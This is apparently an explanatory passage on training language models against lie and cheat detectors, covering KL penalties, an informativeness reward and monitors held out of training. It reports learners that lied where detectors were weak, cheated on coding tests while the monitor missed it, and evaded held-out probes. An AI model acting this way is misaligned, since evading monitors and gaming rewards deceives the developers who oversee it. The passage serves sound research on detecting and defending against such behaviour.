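If the detector missed lies at random, a lie would get an average reward of 2 − 3d, where d is the share of lies it catches. Telling the truth would then get a higher reward than lying once d passed one third. Yet the GRPO learner lied in 93% of its replies when d was 57%, and it switched to honesty only when d reached around 70–75%. The learner was evidently finding the kinds of lie that the detector tended to miss.

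With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, raising the KL penalty also brought lying down towards zero, because the learner had to stay close to an honest starting model. DPO learners lied less than GRPO learners when the detector was weak. DPO trains on a fixed set of replies, so the learner never tries new lies and learns which ones succeed.

These conditions have drawbacks. Raising the detector's catch rate from 68% to 91% also raised its false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. A KL penalty limits exploration, which is how reasoning models find better solutions, and developers of these models have been lowering the penalty or dropping it. Cundy and Gleave used small models that were already fairly honest, and they didn't measure the quality of the replies apart from honesty.

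Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. According to Zhou and Tao, training in that study produced honesty when the KL penalty and the penalty for detection were both high enough. Zhou and Tao's runs all used a very low KL penalty, and the earlier study had often found evasion at that setting. The failures in Zhou and Tao's runs are therefore weak evidence against training with stronger safeguards.

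Another approach is to reward reasoning that is informative about what the model does next. Anwar and colleagues added this term to the reward:

$$\hat I_i=\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)$$

Here x is the task, o_i the output of rollout i, z_i its reasoning, and K the number of rollouts in the group. Suppose a program has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 after the reasoning of three other rollouts. The average of all four is 0.3, so the term is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the program were equally likely after all four, the term would be zero. The term should therefore be small when the reasoning describes an honest method but the program cheats.

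With this term, the learner stopped cheating on programming problems over the course of training, rather than going back to it as before, even though the monitor's verdict was still part of the reward. On a mathematics task, cheating never emerged, and on a third task it became less common but didn't disappear. The term doesn't require anyone to label cheating.

In the follow-up, Anwar and colleagues used a similar reward, without a monitor, to retrain the learner that cheated 86.3% of the time. They limited how much the learner's outputs could change after a given piece of reasoning, so that it couldn't easily give old words new meanings.

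| | Before | After (average of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that pass every test | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheats that the monitor flags | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other rollouts that it flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |

At these rates, the monitor would raise about 128 alarms per 1,000 rollouts instead of 16, even though the learner cheats less than a third as often. A developer who judged the training by the number of alarms would conclude that it had made the learner cheat eight times as often.

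Reported gains from detectors can also include improvements that have little to do with the model being trained. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trained a model to correct false claims, using probes of internal activity as the reward, and reports 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest came from corrections the system made as the model wrote, with the best chosen from 32 attempts.

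### Monitors kept out of training

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor that is not used in training. In the example at the start, the training monitor raises 18 alarms in every case. A separate monitor that catches 80% of cheats would raise 160 if only the signs of cheating had changed, 80 in the mixed case, and 16 if the learner had mostly stopped cheating.

This works only if the held-out monitor relies on different signs from the monitor used in training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains models with one fixed judge and evaluates them with three other monitors. This is a sensible design, but one of the three comes from the same Qwen family as the judge and may miss the same things. Zhou and Tao cite studies in which learners trained to evade one set of probes also evaded probes that weren't used in their training. If that happened in the example, the held-out monitor's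 catch rate could fall to 8%, and it too would raise only 16 alarms.

Developers can avoid this problem when they can check behaviour directly. For programs, they can run hidden tests. On 100 random rollouts from the example, these tests would find about 20, 10 or 2 cheats, depending on the case, which is enough to distinguish a learner that cheats less from one that has only changed its reasoning. No such test exists for sandbagging, and a sample of 100 will usually miss behaviour that occurs once in a thousand rollouts, so developers still need held-out monitors for rare cases.

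Developers also have to be careful how they use a held-out monitor's results. If a developer trains ten models and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, that choice favours models whose misbehaviour the monitor can't detect, even though none of the models was trained on its verdicts.
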